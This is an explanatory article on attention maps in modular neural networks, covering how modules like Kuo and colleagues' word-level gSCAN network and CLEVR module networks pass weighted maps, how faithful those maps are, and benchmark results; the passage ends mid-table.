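# Attention maps in modular neural networks and what they reveal about which object a phrase refers to

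## Attention maps, modules and referring phrases

A neural network that carries out the command "push the small blue cylinder" needs some internal way to single out one object in the scene. In most networks, that selection is spread over thousands of unlabeled numbers. A smaller family of networks makes the selection visible in attention maps, which are grids of weights over an image or scene. These networks consist of modules, small neural networks that each handle one word or operation and pass attention maps to each other. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, built such a network and used this command to illustrate it.

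If the agent pushes the wrong object, a person can check the phrase's attention map to see which object the network treated as the small blue cylinder. If the weight is on a green cylinder, the mistake began when the network interpreted the phrase. If the weight is on the right object, the fault is probably in a later step, such as choosing the next move. This diagnosis is only as reliable as the connection between the map and the agent's behaviour, which needs separate evidence.

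### Weights over a grid

Image networks usually convert a picture into a grid of features, where each region has a list of numbers that describes what is there. In a simple grid world, the features can be a row of zeros and ones, with one slot for "blue", one for "cylinder" and one for each size. For a photograph, the features are the outputs of a trained network, and a person cannot read them directly.

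An attention map assigns one weight to each cell of that grid, and the network multiplies the features in each cell by its weight. A weight of 0.9 leaves a cell's features almost intact and a weight of 0.02 nearly erases them, so the next computation works mostly from the heavily weighted cells. Saying that a module "attends to" a cell means only that it gives the cell a large weight.

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) used such weights to caption photographs. For each word of the caption, their network computed a new map and added the weighted features into a single vector, from which it produced the word. Module networks often keep the weighted grid instead, so that the next module still has locations to work with. The maps also gave some insight into mistakes. For wrong captions such as "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", Xu and colleagues displayed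 the parts of the picture that received the most weight at the word in question.

### Softmax and sigmoid

A network first gives each cell a score, which can be any number, and then converts the scores into weights. Two conversions are common, and they produce maps that a person has to read differently. Softmax divides each cell's exponentiated score by the total over all cells:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

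The weights therefore always sum to 1. Sigmoid handles each cell separately:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}$$

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the sum can be anything from near 0 to near the number of cells. Take three cells, where a score of 2 marks a good match for a word and a score of −2 a poor one:

| Scores | Softmax weights | Sigmoid weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −2, −2 (one match) | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 |
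| 2, 2, −2 (two matches) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.12 |
| −2, −2, −2 (no match) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 |

The first cell is the same in the first and second rows, but its softmax weight drops from 0.96 to 0.50 because a second cell now matches too. Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Better Models, Faster Training*, describe this as competition because raising one softmax weight necessarily lowers the others, whereas each sigmoid weight depends only on its own score. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, give the example of cars. Under softmax, a single car ideally gets a weight of 1, and two cars get one-half each, so they chose sigmoid for their own network.

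The last row is more important for diagnosis. Three good matches, with scores of 2, 2 and 2, would also give softmax weights of one-third each, so the map alone cannot show whether all three objects match or none do. Sigmoid gives different weights in the two cases. But softmax is a reasonable fit for a phrase like "the small blue cylinder", which is meant to pick out exactly one object, and Kuo and colleagues use it throughout.

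### From a sentence to a network

Each module performs one operation, and the network reuses it wherever that operation is needed. For example, "push the small blue cylinder" and "walk to the blue square" use the same "blue" module, with the same learned parameters. A parser, usually a separate program, assigns each sentence a structure called a parse, which records which words modify which. The parse determines how the modules are connected, so the connections change from sentence to sentence. In the first sentence, "small" and "blue" both modify "cylinder", and the phrase "the small blue cylinder" refers to the object to be pushed.

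The system turns the parse into a network by putting a module at each node of the tree and connecting the modules along the branches. Each child module passes its output up to its parent, and the module at the root produces the action or the answer. In a simple version of the example, the cylinder module marks every cylinder and passes its map up. The module for "blue" keeps the blue ones, the module for "small" keeps the smaller of those, and the module for "push" receives a map with most of its weight on one cell.

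The order in which a network applies filters can matter. In a scene with a tiny red cylinder, a medium blue one and a large blue one, "the small blue cylinder" refers to the medium one, which is small for a blue cylinder. A network that strictly filtered for "small" before "blue" would keep only the tiny red cylinder and then be left with no blue object. A wrong parse can thus make the network choose the wrong object even if every module works well.

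### The first neural module networks

The design goes back to Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Module Networks*, who used it to answer questions about images. Their starting observation was that questions share parts: "where is the dog?" has something in common both with "what color is the dog?" and with "where is the cat?". An earlier version of the work, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), sets out the operations:

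- *Attend* takes the image and produces a map of the places that match a word, such as "dog". The follow-up *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) calls this operation *find*.
- *Re-attend* turns one map into another. The version for "above" shifts the weight upward, and the version for "not" moves it away from the places that had it.
- *Combine* merges two maps, for example by keeping only the places active in both.
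- *Classify* takes a map and the image and produces an answer, such as a color.
- *Measure* produces an answer from a map alone, which suits counting and questions about whether something exists.

To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one attend module marks the circles and another marks the red shapes. A re-attend module shifts the circle map upward. A combine module intersects the result with the map of red shapes, and a measure module checks whether anything remains. The maps in this system are unnormalized, meaning their weights need not sum to 1, which is part of why the measure module can count.

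Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together, using only images, questions and answers. They stress that module names like "dog" and "and" are a notational convenience. The attend module for "dog" learned to locate dogs, and the combine module for "and" learned to compute an intersection, because each had to be useful in many different questions, not because anyone programmed them to. This reuse encourages modules to learn the intended meaning but does not guarantee it, and much of the later argument about trusting the maps starts from that lack of a guarantee.

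On SHAPES, a synthetic set of 244 questions about colored shapes, the network answered 90.6 percent correctly. An earlier model that encoded the question as a sequence reached 65.3 percent, and always giving the most common answer would have reached 63.0. Photographs were harder, and for them the final system averaged the module network's answer with that of a second network, which read the whole question as a sequence of words. In the development test, the modules alone scored 42.7 percent and the two networks together scored 54.8. So a sizeable part of the system's accuracy on photographs depended on the second network, whose contribution the attention maps don't show.

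*A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) traces ViperGPT, VisProg and GENOME back to modular neural networks. These later systems still compose steps, but they do so by generating Python programs that call separately trained vision models.

### Three things called attention maps

The same phrase, and often the same kind of colored overlay on a picture, covers three different objects.

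In the discussion of module networks, an "attention map" is an intermediate result that one module passes to another and that the receiving module computes with. Changing the map would change the input to the rest of the network.

A gradient heat map, by contrast, is computed after the network has run, and no part of the network receives it as input. The best-known method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It takes one output, such as the score for "cat", and calculates how much that score would change with small changes in each channel of a late layer's features. It averages these gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels, and discards negative values. In the image classifiers the paper describes, the result is a coarse 14-by-14 grid. The method works on many existing networks without altering them, which is its great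 practical advantage.

Mascharka and colleagues show why this matters for intermediate steps. They took a module network that does not pass attention maps and made a gradient heat map for a step that should single out a brown cylinder. When they replaced a later module that identifies color with one that identifies size, the heat map for the earlier step changed. The earlier step runs before the replaced module, so the change can only have come from the heat map method, which works backward from the output through everything in between.

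The third kind is found inside transformers, the design behind current language and vision-language models. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), each position in the input has a query, a key and a value vector. The model takes the dot product of a query with every key, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions in each key, and applies softmax to get weights on the values. These weights are part of the computation, but no designer tied any of them to a particular word or operation, and a large model has many layers of them. They can be poor guides to which object a phrase describes. *AnswerMap* (2026) found that the raw attention of a vision-language model performed at or below chance on that task, even at the best of its 36 layers.

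### Referent, faithfulness and plausibility

The referent of a phrase is the object, or set of objects, that the phrase picks out in a given scene. For example, "the small bottle" and "the large bottle" can refer to the same bottle, depending on which other bottles are around it (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020, *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*). A wrong-object error occurs when the model acts on, or answers about, something other than the referent.

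An attention map can look right without accurately describing what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's decision. If the map for "small blue cylinder" highlights the right cylinder but the agent's next move depends on some other signal, the map is plausible but unfaithful. A blurry map that spreads over empty cells may be faithful if the next module used those blurred weights.

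To show how the two can differ, they describe an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

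Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that faithfulness tests should not rely on people's judgement of the explanations, on how well users perform, or on labels of the right answer. Such labels are ruled out because an explanation of a wrong decision ought to show the wrong reasoning. They also reject the idea that a model can earn trust by being "inherently interpretable". That claim needs checking like any other, and people make a very similar one about module networks.

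Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case where it fails. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary with the model, the task and the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view. For attention maps, the useful question is therefore how far a given map can be trusted, in which network and for which phrases.

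### Two test worlds: gSCAN and CLEVR

Researchers can check an attention map against a phrase's referent only if they know what every object in the scene is and where it is. Most work on module networks therefore uses artificial worlds.

In gSCAN ("grounded SCAN"), a benchmark by Ruis and colleagues, an agent on a 6 by 6 grid follows commands such as "walk to the small red circle". The objects are circles, squares and cylinders in four colors and four sizes, and the agent can walk, turn, push, pull or stay put. The network receives a symbolic description of each cell instead of a picture. Every command has exactly one possible target, and a command with a size word always comes with a distractor of another size, so the agent needs the size word to identify the target. gSCAN mainly tests how networks handle new combinations. One test holds out every training example in which a circle of size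 2 counts as "small". A standard network without modules carried out 97.7 percent of ordinary test commands exactly, but only 35 percent in that test. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a general-purpose transformer does well on most of the benchmark's tests, so gSCAN is no longer hard overall.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of the same name, with about a million questions about 100,000 rendered images. Each image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colors. Each question comes with a program, a series of named operations that yields the answer. For example, "How many red things are there?" becomes a filter for red followed by a count. The program specifies which operations a module network should carry out, and the recorded object positions can be used to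 work out where each attention map should fall. Here too the original task is close to solved, since the network of Mascharka and colleagues reached 99.1 percent accuracy in 2018. But the rendering software is still in use. *CVT-Bench* (2026) generated 100 new scenes with it to test how current vision-language models handle changes of viewpoint.

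## A network with one module per word

A gSCAN command takes several actions to carry out, so a network has to choose a move, process the changed scene and choose again. Kuo and colleagues built such a network almost entirely from modules for individual words, including "circle", "small", "yellow", verbs like "push" and adverbs like "cautiously". These modules pass each other only attention maps, so anything the "circle" module contributes to the agent's choice goes through a map that a person can look at.

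### From the parse to a tree of modules

Each module in the tree is a recurrent neural network (RNN). An RNN's memory is its hidden state, a list of numbers it carries from one time step to the next. The modules need memory because the right action can depend on what the agent has already done. In gSCAN, for example, objects of sizes 3 and 4 are heavy, and the agent must push them twice to move them one cell, so some part of the network has to keep track of whether the first push has happened.

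When a word first appears in a training command, the system adds a module for it with random weights. A few words take more than one input. For example, "grab" involves someone who grabs and something to be grabbed. Labels on the branches keep these inputs in a consistent order.

The root module also has a linear layer that turns its hidden state into probabilities for the six possible actions: walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. After the agent acts, every module in the tree runs again on the new observation.

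### What one module computes

At each time step a module does two calculations. It starts with its attention map:

$$att_t^w = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{MLP}\left(h_{t-1}^w,\ obs_t \odot att_t^{c_1},\ \ldots,\ obs_t \odot att_t^{c_n}\right)\right)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $w$ is the module's word and $t$ is the time step.
- $obs_t$ is the observation, a grid of features with 50 numbers per cell. A convolutional network, which learns together with the modules, computes it from the symbolic description of the scene.
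- $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ are the module's children, and $att_t^{c_1}$ is the map that the first child has just passed up.
- $\odot$ multiplies the features in each cell by that cell's weight.
- $h_{t-1}^w$ is the module's own hidden state from the previous step, a vector of 20 numbers.
- MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network without memory. Here it combines all these inputs into one score per cell.
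- Softmax turns the 36 scores, one per cell, into weights.

The module then updates its memory:

$$o_t^w,\ h_t^w = \mathrm{RNN}^w\left(obs_t \odot att_t^w,\ h_{t-1}^w\right)$$

The module then weights the full observation by the map it has just computed and uses the result to update its hidden state from $h_{t-1}^w$ to $h_t^w$. The RNN's output for that step is $o_t^w$. The parent module receives only $att_t^w$.

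If "yellow" has "small" as its only child, the "yellow" module receives the "small" map and uses it to fade out most of the scene. It then scores every cell using what is left and its own memory, and passes the resulting map to its parent. A leaf module, such as "circle", has no child, so it works from the whole scene.

The equations do not require the "yellow" module to keep its weight on cells that the "small" module picked out. If the modules behave like a series of filters, they learned to do so because it was useful in training. The hidden states also hold information that no attention map shows, and they may carry it from one module to the next.

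### Learning from actions alone

The training data pair each command and scene with a correct sequence of actions. At every step the network assigns probabilities to the next action, and training adjusts all the modules and the convolutional network together to make the correct action more probable. In symbols, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(a_t^*)$$

where $a_t^*$ is the correct action at step $t$. The data contain no labels for what any word refers to, or even for which words refer to objects. The "circle" module gets only indirect feedback, which reaches it from the root's action by way of the maps in between.

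As in the first module networks, reusing a module across commands pushes it toward its word's meaning. A map that marks circles helps with every command about a circle, while a map that marks, say, the nearest object would help with only a few.

### "Small yellow circle" step by step

Kuo and colleagues show the maps for the command "walk to a small yellow circle while spinning". The "circle" module puts weight on all the circles, "small" narrows this to the small ones, and "yellow" narrows it to the circle that fits all three words. The network therefore applies "small" before "yellow", the order in which strict filters can lose the right object.

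An invented scene shows how the network can still resolve the phrase. It contains a red circle of size 1 and two yellow circles, of sizes 2 and 4. gSCAN's rules for building scenes settle which one the phrase means. For "the small square", Ruis and colleagues place a larger square of any color in the scene, but for "the small yellow square" they place a larger yellow square. Size thus counts relative to the objects that fit the rest of the phrase. The small yellow circle is the yellow one of size 2, although the red circle is smaller. (A real gSCAN scene would have a second red circle of another size, which the example leaves out to keep the arithmetic short.)

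| Module | Red circle, size 1 | Yellow circle, size 2 | Yellow circle, size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "circle" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "small" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "yellow" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All three objects are circles, so "circle" gives them equal weights. "Small" then shifts weight toward the smaller ones. "Yellow" multiplies the red circle's weight by 0 and the other two by 1, which leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing these by their total of 0.4 gives the last row. The real module uses a learned function instead of multiplying and renormalizing, and a real softmax would give the red circle a tiny weight rather than exactly 0.

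The "small" map peaks on the wrong object, yet the network resolves the phrase correctly. Someone who looked only at that map would report an error the network did not make. The map for the whole phrase comes from its topmost module, in this case "yellow".

The network can identify the right circle because the weights are graded. The yellow circle of size 2 gets half the weight of the red one but three times the weight of the other yellow circle, and the last step preserves that 3-to-1 ratio. If "small" gave weights of 1, 0 and 0, it would rule out both yellow circles. With graded weights and plain multiplication, the order of the two words makes no difference. Applying "yellow" first gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and then applying "small" gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25 again.

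A learned module handles very small weights less well than this arithmetic does. Weights of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 would also lead to 0.75 and 0.25 after renormalizing, but the "yellow" module would have to distinguish two circles using features at about one percent of their normal strength. A sharply peaked "small" map is therefore riskier for this phrase than a blurry one, even though it seems to single out an object more clearly.

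### One module for small and large

Judging whether an object is small requires similar computation to judging whether it is large. Kuo and colleagues therefore used WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to find synonyms and antonyms and had them share a module. The module for "small" and "large" has one RNN and two map outputs, and the system uses the output that matches the word in the command.

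During training they also added a loss that pushes the two maps apart. They describe it as a negative Hausdorff distance (the Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two sets of points are), which for such maps comes down to minimizing the total of their product:

$$\sum_i att_i^{small} \cdot att_i^{large}$$

The sum runs over all cells $i$. If the "small" weights for the three circles are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the "large" weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the sum is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21. Two identical maps with a weight of 1/3 on each circle would give 0.33, and two maps that give weight to none of the same cells would give 0. Requiring one map to be the negative of the other would be a mistake, because an object that isn't small need not be large. It may be a square when the command is about circles, and then both maps should ignore it.

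This loss could work against the graded weights that the earlier example needed. It reaches 0 only if each object is missing from at least one of the two maps, so neither map could rank all three circles. The loss on the actions presumably stops training from going that far. Every module network in the published comparison used the antonym loss, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

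The two maps can also be combined into a size ordering:

$$\frac{-att^{small} + att^{large}}{2}$$

With the same weights this gives −0.25, 0 and 0.25, which puts the circles in order of size. In Kuo and colleagues' example, lightness in the combined map varies with the circle's size. Softmax makes each weight depend on the other cells, so it is safer to read the result as a ranking within one scene than as the absolute scale of sizes they describe. An empty cell would also get a value near 0, like the middle circle, so a reader needs to know where the objects are.

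### Maps across training

Researchers can inspect the maps at any point in training to see how a module learns its word. For "walk to a small cylinder while spinning", the maps start out uniform or random. The "cylinder" module is the first to identify the right shapes, and the "small" module takes longer. At one intermediate stage, the "small" module's map picks out the smaller cylinders but still ranks them in the wrong order. This sequence is plausible because the "small" module receives its input through the "cylinder" map, so it has little to compare until that map is usable.

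These are examples, however, and Kuo and colleagues do not score the maps, for instance by counting how often "small" or "yellow" puts most of its weight on the right cell, either on ordinary commands or on new combinations. Such a count would be possible because gSCAN records the position of every object. They measured exact match, the share of commands for which the agent produces the whole action sequence correctly. A high score means that the agent usually dealt with the right object, but it is weaker evidence about each word's map.

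### Maps or vectors as messages

Kuo and colleagues tested the choice to have modules pass up only maps by building two other versions of the network. In one, each module passes up a state vector of 20 numbers instead of a map. In the other, it passes up both. They compared the three versions on ordinary commands and on gSCAN's tests of new combinations, two of which concern color and shape. In the yellow-square test, training includes yellow squares as targets, but commands refer to them only as "the square", "the small square" or "the big square", never "the yellow square". In the red-square test, red squares appear in training only in the background, never as the target.

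| Message to the parent | Ordinary commands | Yellow squares | Red squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| State vector only | 49.8 ± 5.1 | 4.4 ± 2.9 | 5.5 ± 1.8 |
| State vector and map | 96.1 ± 1.4 | 79.4 ± 32.7 | 43.9 ± 15.4 |
| Map only | 96.7 ± 0.6 | 94.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 10.8 |

The figures are percentages of exact matches, with the standard deviation over three training runs. For comparison, the standard network without modules reached 55.0 percent on yellow squares and 23.5 percent on red squares.

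Kuo and colleagues offer the explanation that modules need a common language. State vectors can become a code that works only between modules that have trained together. "Yellow" and "square" never occur in the same phrase during training, so the "yellow" module has no chance to learn the "square" module's code. An attention map has the same format whichever module produces it, because each weight corresponds to a place in the grid.

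The evidence for this is uneven. The network with vectors alone does very badly, but it also fails half of the ordinary commands, so part of the problem is that it never learned the task properly. Comparing the version with both vectors and maps to the version with maps alone is cleaner, since the two are equally good on ordinary commands. Adding a vector gives the modules strictly more information, yet the average falls by about 16 points on yellow squares and 24 on red squares. With three runs and a standard deviation of 33 points, the yellow-square gap could come from a single bad run. The red-square gap is somewhat better supported.

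The equal scores on ordinary commands are a reason for caution when interpreting the maps. A network that passes vectors as well as maps can follow 96 percent of those commands, but its accuracy doesn't show how much it relies on the maps.

### The choice of parser

The results above come from networks that used a semantic parser, which turns a command into a logical formula. Kuo and colleagues also tried two off-the-shelf parsers for general English. A constituency parser groups words into nested phrases, and a dependency parser links each word to the word it modifies. On yellow squares, networks scored 94.9 percent with the semantic parser, 80.8 with the constituency parser and 58.4 with the dependency parser. On the test of relative size, in which a circle of size 2 is called "small" for the first time, they scored 76.8, 53.0 and 28.3 percent, in the same order.

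They suggest that semantic parses work better because they stay the same when the wording changes. But their semantic parser is a rewritten version of the grammar that generated gSCAN's commands, an advantage that a robot listening to ordinary speech would not have. Gao, Huang and Mooney (2020), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, had already noted that the design relies heavily on parsers for its structure. Their own network represents the objects as a graph and needs no parse. It reached 87.3 percent on relative size, although results varied widely between runs.

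### New directions and adverbs

Commands with a new direction and commands with adverbs remained hard. In the novel-direction test, the target always lies south-west of the agent, a direction that never occurs in training. The network of Kuo and colleagues carried out 11.5 percent of these commands, with a standard deviation of 8.2. This is poor, but it was the best result at the time, since the other networks scored at or near 0. On commands with "cautiously", which means looking both ways before each step, the network's score rose from 1.1 percent after one training example to 36.9 after ten and 46.3 after fifty. The standard network reached only 4.6 percent with fifty. On "pull" combined with "while spinning", a pair that never occurs in training, the module network scored 21.0 percent and the standard one 22.7.

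Adding state vectors to the messages did not help. That version scored 13.3 percent on "pull while spinning" and 45.8 percent after fifty examples of "cautiously". This suggests that the attention maps may not be the cause of the poor results, although a grid of weights over places suits "yellow" much better than "cautiously", which describes a way of moving.

Results from other networks suggest that agents mostly fail these commands after finding the target. In the novel-direction test, Ruis and colleagues' standard network attended to the correct cell, but the agent typically walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, tested this more directly by adding the number of the target's cell to the command. Their transformer still carried out none of the novel-direction commands and only 23.4 percent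 of the "pull while spinning" commands. On the adverb tests, Qiu and colleagues compared where their transformer's agent stopped with where the target was. The two matched in 97.9 percent of the "cautiously" commands, though none of the action sequences was correct, and in 88.2 percent of the "pull while spinning" commands.

Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, divide gSCAN's tests along this line. Some require a familiar kind of output for a new combination of inputs, such as recognizing a red square as the goal. Others require a new combination of outputs, such as turning left four times and then pulling. They judged that no general approach had worked well on the second kind, and proposed generating example commands for the current scene, with actions for each, to guide a transformer.

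The module network could well fail in the same way, with the agent taking a wrong turn even though the maps mark the right object. Without scores for the maps, there is no way to tell how often this happens.

Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, divided the work differently, with one module each for perception, navigation, interaction with the object, and manner of movement. They trained each module separately on correct inputs and outputs, and added generated commands with 150 more adverbs to the training data. Their system reached 80.0 percent on "cautiously" after five examples and 76.8 percent on "pull while spinning", but 0 percent on novel directions. A network without modules reached 76.3 percent on "cautiously" with the same adverbs, so most of the gain there came from the extra data. The modules mattered more on "pull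 while spinning", where the network without them reached only 25.3 percent.

The perception module in this system outputs the row and column of the target. A person can check that answer even more easily than a map, but it gives no clue as to which word led to a wrong one. (For the network of Kuo and colleagues, Ruis and Lake list somewhat different scores, including 80.2 percent on red squares and 5.7 on novel directions, probably from another version of the paper.)

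### How much of a command gSCAN tests

A high score on gSCAN is good evidence about each word's module only if the agent needs every word. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found in *ReaSCAN* that it often doesn't. In the yellow-square test, identifying the target requires both color and shape in 62.7 percent of the examples. Color alone is enough in 25.2 percent, shape alone in 10.6 percent, and either one in 1.4 percent. For red squares, both are necessary in 62.5 percent.

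The module network failed 5.1 percent of the commands on yellow squares. Even if all of those failures fell on examples that need both words, it would have succeeded on about 92 percent of such examples, so this result holds up well. On red squares it failed 32.3 percent, and in the same worst case it would have succeeded on only about 48 percent of the examples that need both words.

Wu and colleagues raise two further objections. First, the words of a gSCAN command can be scrambled without making it ambiguous, so the benchmark does not test whether a network understands how the words relate. This is a serious gap when testing a network whose whole structure comes from a parse. Second, most objects in a scene do not affect the answer. If the command asks for a small red circle, only the other red circle competes with the target, and one could change or move nearly everything else without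 affecting the correct actions.

Their own benchmark, ReaSCAN, keeps the grid world but adds relative clauses, as in "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". Swapping the two descriptions now changes the referent. The scenes also include distractors that would become the target if a network missed an adjective, ignored a clause or mixed up two objects. On commands with two relative clauses, the standard network scored 89.8 percent with randomly chosen distractors but only 52.8 percent with these. The graph network of Gao and colleagues scored 80.3 percent on gSCAN's red squares but 42.1 percent on ReaSCAN's version of that test, where the commands are also more complex.

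### Later results on both benchmarks

A network doesn't need word modules to handle gSCAN's new combinations of color, shape and size. Qiu and colleagues' transformer, which has no modules for particular words, scored 99.9 percent on yellow squares, 99.3 on red squares and 99.0 on relative size. Its accuracy on most tests dropped sharply when they used less than about 40 percent of the 360,000 training examples. But with the full training set it beat the module network on all three tests, so the argument for word modules now depends more on what people can see in their maps than on accuracy.

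Sikarwar and colleagues improved on this transformer and reached an average of 82.2 percent on ReaSCAN's tests of new combinations. To find the cause of the remaining errors, they gave the network the target's cell number, and its accuracy rose to 99.9 percent on every test. They also trained a linear classifier to read the target's position from the network's internal features, and the classifier was wrong on 88 percent of the commands that the network got wrong. So on ReaSCAN, unlike on gSCAN's directions and adverbs, the main difficulty is finding the right object.

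One of ReaSCAN's tests is flawed because it requires networks to follow a chain of two "that is" clauses, which the training commands don't teach. For example, the target might be a red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder that is in the same column as a green circle. The training commands join two clauses only with "and", and both clauses describe the first object, so a network can't learn from them that the second "that is" describes the cylinder. The transformer scored 27.3 percent, and in 93 percent of cases it gave the same answer as when Sikarwar and colleagues replaced the second "that is" with "and". After training on some of these chains, it scored 85.6 percent on commands with an even longer chain. Counting the original failures as wrong-object errors would treat a reading that the training data allowed as a mistake.

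The same team built a smaller task in which a network only has to point to the cell that a phrase describes. A transformer with a single attention layer and a single head solved it for phrases with size, color and shape. It also solved it for "small blue cylinder" when that phrase was left out of training. For phrases with only color and shape, the team worked out the full computation. Each cell's score is a sum with one large term for every word that matches the cell's object. For "red cylinder", a red cylinder gets two large terms, a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one, and a green square gets none. The network adds these terms in a single step, and no module passes a narrower selection on to the next.

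Modular designs remained in use. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) reported the best results on ReaSCAN up to then with a system in which a large language model translates the sentence into a logical program. For each word in the program, a neural network gives every object a score between 0 and 1. All words share this network, which receives a numerical representation of the word and the object's features, so what it learns about one word can carry over to words with similar meanings. The system then multiplies the scores, as in the worked example with the three circles, but here multiplication is the system's actual rule.

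An earlier system that Kamali and colleagues built on used the lowest score instead of the product. If an object scores 0.6 for "small" and 0.9 for "yellow", the lowest score stays at 0.6 even if "yellow" falls to 0.7. The product falls from 0.54 to 0.42, so every word affects the outcome and every word's score receives feedback in training. Kamali and colleagues also replaced the softmax that the earlier system used to select an object, arguing that when several objects match, softmax can lower all their scores or exaggerate small differences between them. They rescale the scores linearly, so that the best match gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

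## How the design of a network limits what its maps can show

Reading an attention map means making an inference: the map highlights object X, so the phrase refers to X for this model. The inference needs three premises:

1. Nothing but the map carries information about the phrase to the next module.
2. The next module uses the objects in the highlighted cells.
3. The module does the job its name suggests.

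Readers can check many of these limits on paper, because a network's equations and layer sizes show which routes information can take, though not which of them the network uses after training.

### What one module passes to the next

Kuo and colleagues use the strictest design. Each child module passes its parent 36 weights, one for each cell of a 6 by 6 grid, and nothing else. The child's hidden state can therefore affect the parent only by changing those weights.

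The CLEVR network of Mascharka and colleagues follows nearly the same rule. A filtering module, such as the one for "large", receives a map and the image's features, which have 128 numbers per cell. It multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight and runs two layers of 3-by-3 filters over the result. It then reduces each cell to a single score, which a sigmoid turns into the new weight. The message has 196 weights on the original 14-by-14 grid and 784 on the finer grid of the final version. Other modules return maps too:

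- *And* and *Or* have no learned parameters. In each cell, And takes the smaller of two weights and Or takes the larger.
- *Relate*, for phrases like "to the right of", uses filters that skip cells and so cover more ground. An object on the far left can then affect weights on the far right.
- *Same*, for phrases like "the same color as", finds the cell with the highest weight and multiplies its features by those of every other cell. A final layer uses these products to pick out the objects that share the property. It also receives the incoming map, because it has to leave out the original object.

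The rule applies only to the part of the program that finds objects, not the part that describes them. *Query* modules, which identify a property such as color, and the module that compares two properties both output 128 numbers per cell. For "What color is the large cube?", a person can use the maps to follow the search for the cube, but not the step from the cube to the answer.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, replaced the fixed program with a controller. This network reads the question and, at every step, gives each module a weight and a text vector $c$ that represents the relevant words. The modules store their maps on a stack, taking inputs off the top and putting results back. They compute the following:

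- *Find*: $a_{out} = \mathrm{conv}_2(\mathrm{conv}_1(x) \odot Wc)$
- *Transform*: $a_{out} = \mathrm{conv}_2(\mathrm{conv}_1(x) \odot W_1\sum(a \odot x) \odot W_2c)$
- *And*: $a_{out} = \min(a_1, a_2)$
- *Or*: $a_{out} = \max(a_1, a_2)$
- *Filter*: $a_{out} = \mathrm{And}(a, \mathrm{Find}())$

Here $x$ is the grid of image features, $a$ is an incoming map, each conv is a layer of filters, each $W$ is a learned matrix, and the sum runs over all cells. Find matches the features against the words. Transform does the same but also uses a summary of the features that the incoming map highlights. This summary adds up all the cells, so Transform can handle "right of" only if the features contain information about position.

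Filter takes the minimum of a cell's earlier weight and the weight from its own Find step, so it can lower a cell's weight but never raise it. The Find step uses the whole image instead of the earlier selection, so it couldn't identify a blue cylinder that is small compared with the others. This doesn't matter in CLEVR, where objects come in two fixed sizes.

Hu and colleagues run all the modules at every step and average their outputs using the controller's weights. Averaging lets the system learn from answers without examples of correct programs, but it can produce a map that mixes the outputs of several modules. For example, Filter and Transform each take one map off the stack and put one back. If the controller gives Filter a weight of 0.7 and Transform 0.3, the new map is 0.7 times Filter's output plus 0.3 times Transform's, and a bright cell may come from either.

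The text vector is a side channel, a route by which information can reach the output without appearing in the maps. The module that produces the answer also receives this vector, which it needs to determine whether the question is about color or size. But the controller builds the vector from encodings computed by a recurrent network that processed the whole question in both directions, so the encoding of "color" can include information about "cube". If cubes in the training data were usually red, the network could use that pattern to answer without attending to the right cube.

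In the fourth design, the modules exchange more general features instead of maps. *CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced IEP-Ref, a network that marks the objects a phrase refers to in CLEVR scenes. Its modules, which come from an earlier question-answering network, pass each other 128 numbers for each cell of a 20-by-20 grid. Modules that take one input also add it to their result, so an earlier module's output can pass through later ones largely unchanged. The network's Segment module learned to turn the last module's output into a mask of the referent. To see the intermediate steps, Liu and colleagues attached it to the earlier modules as well. Each mask it produces may leave out most of the information in the module's output.

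| Network | Message between modules | Numbers per message | Main routes outside the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | Softmax map | 36 | Each module's memory |
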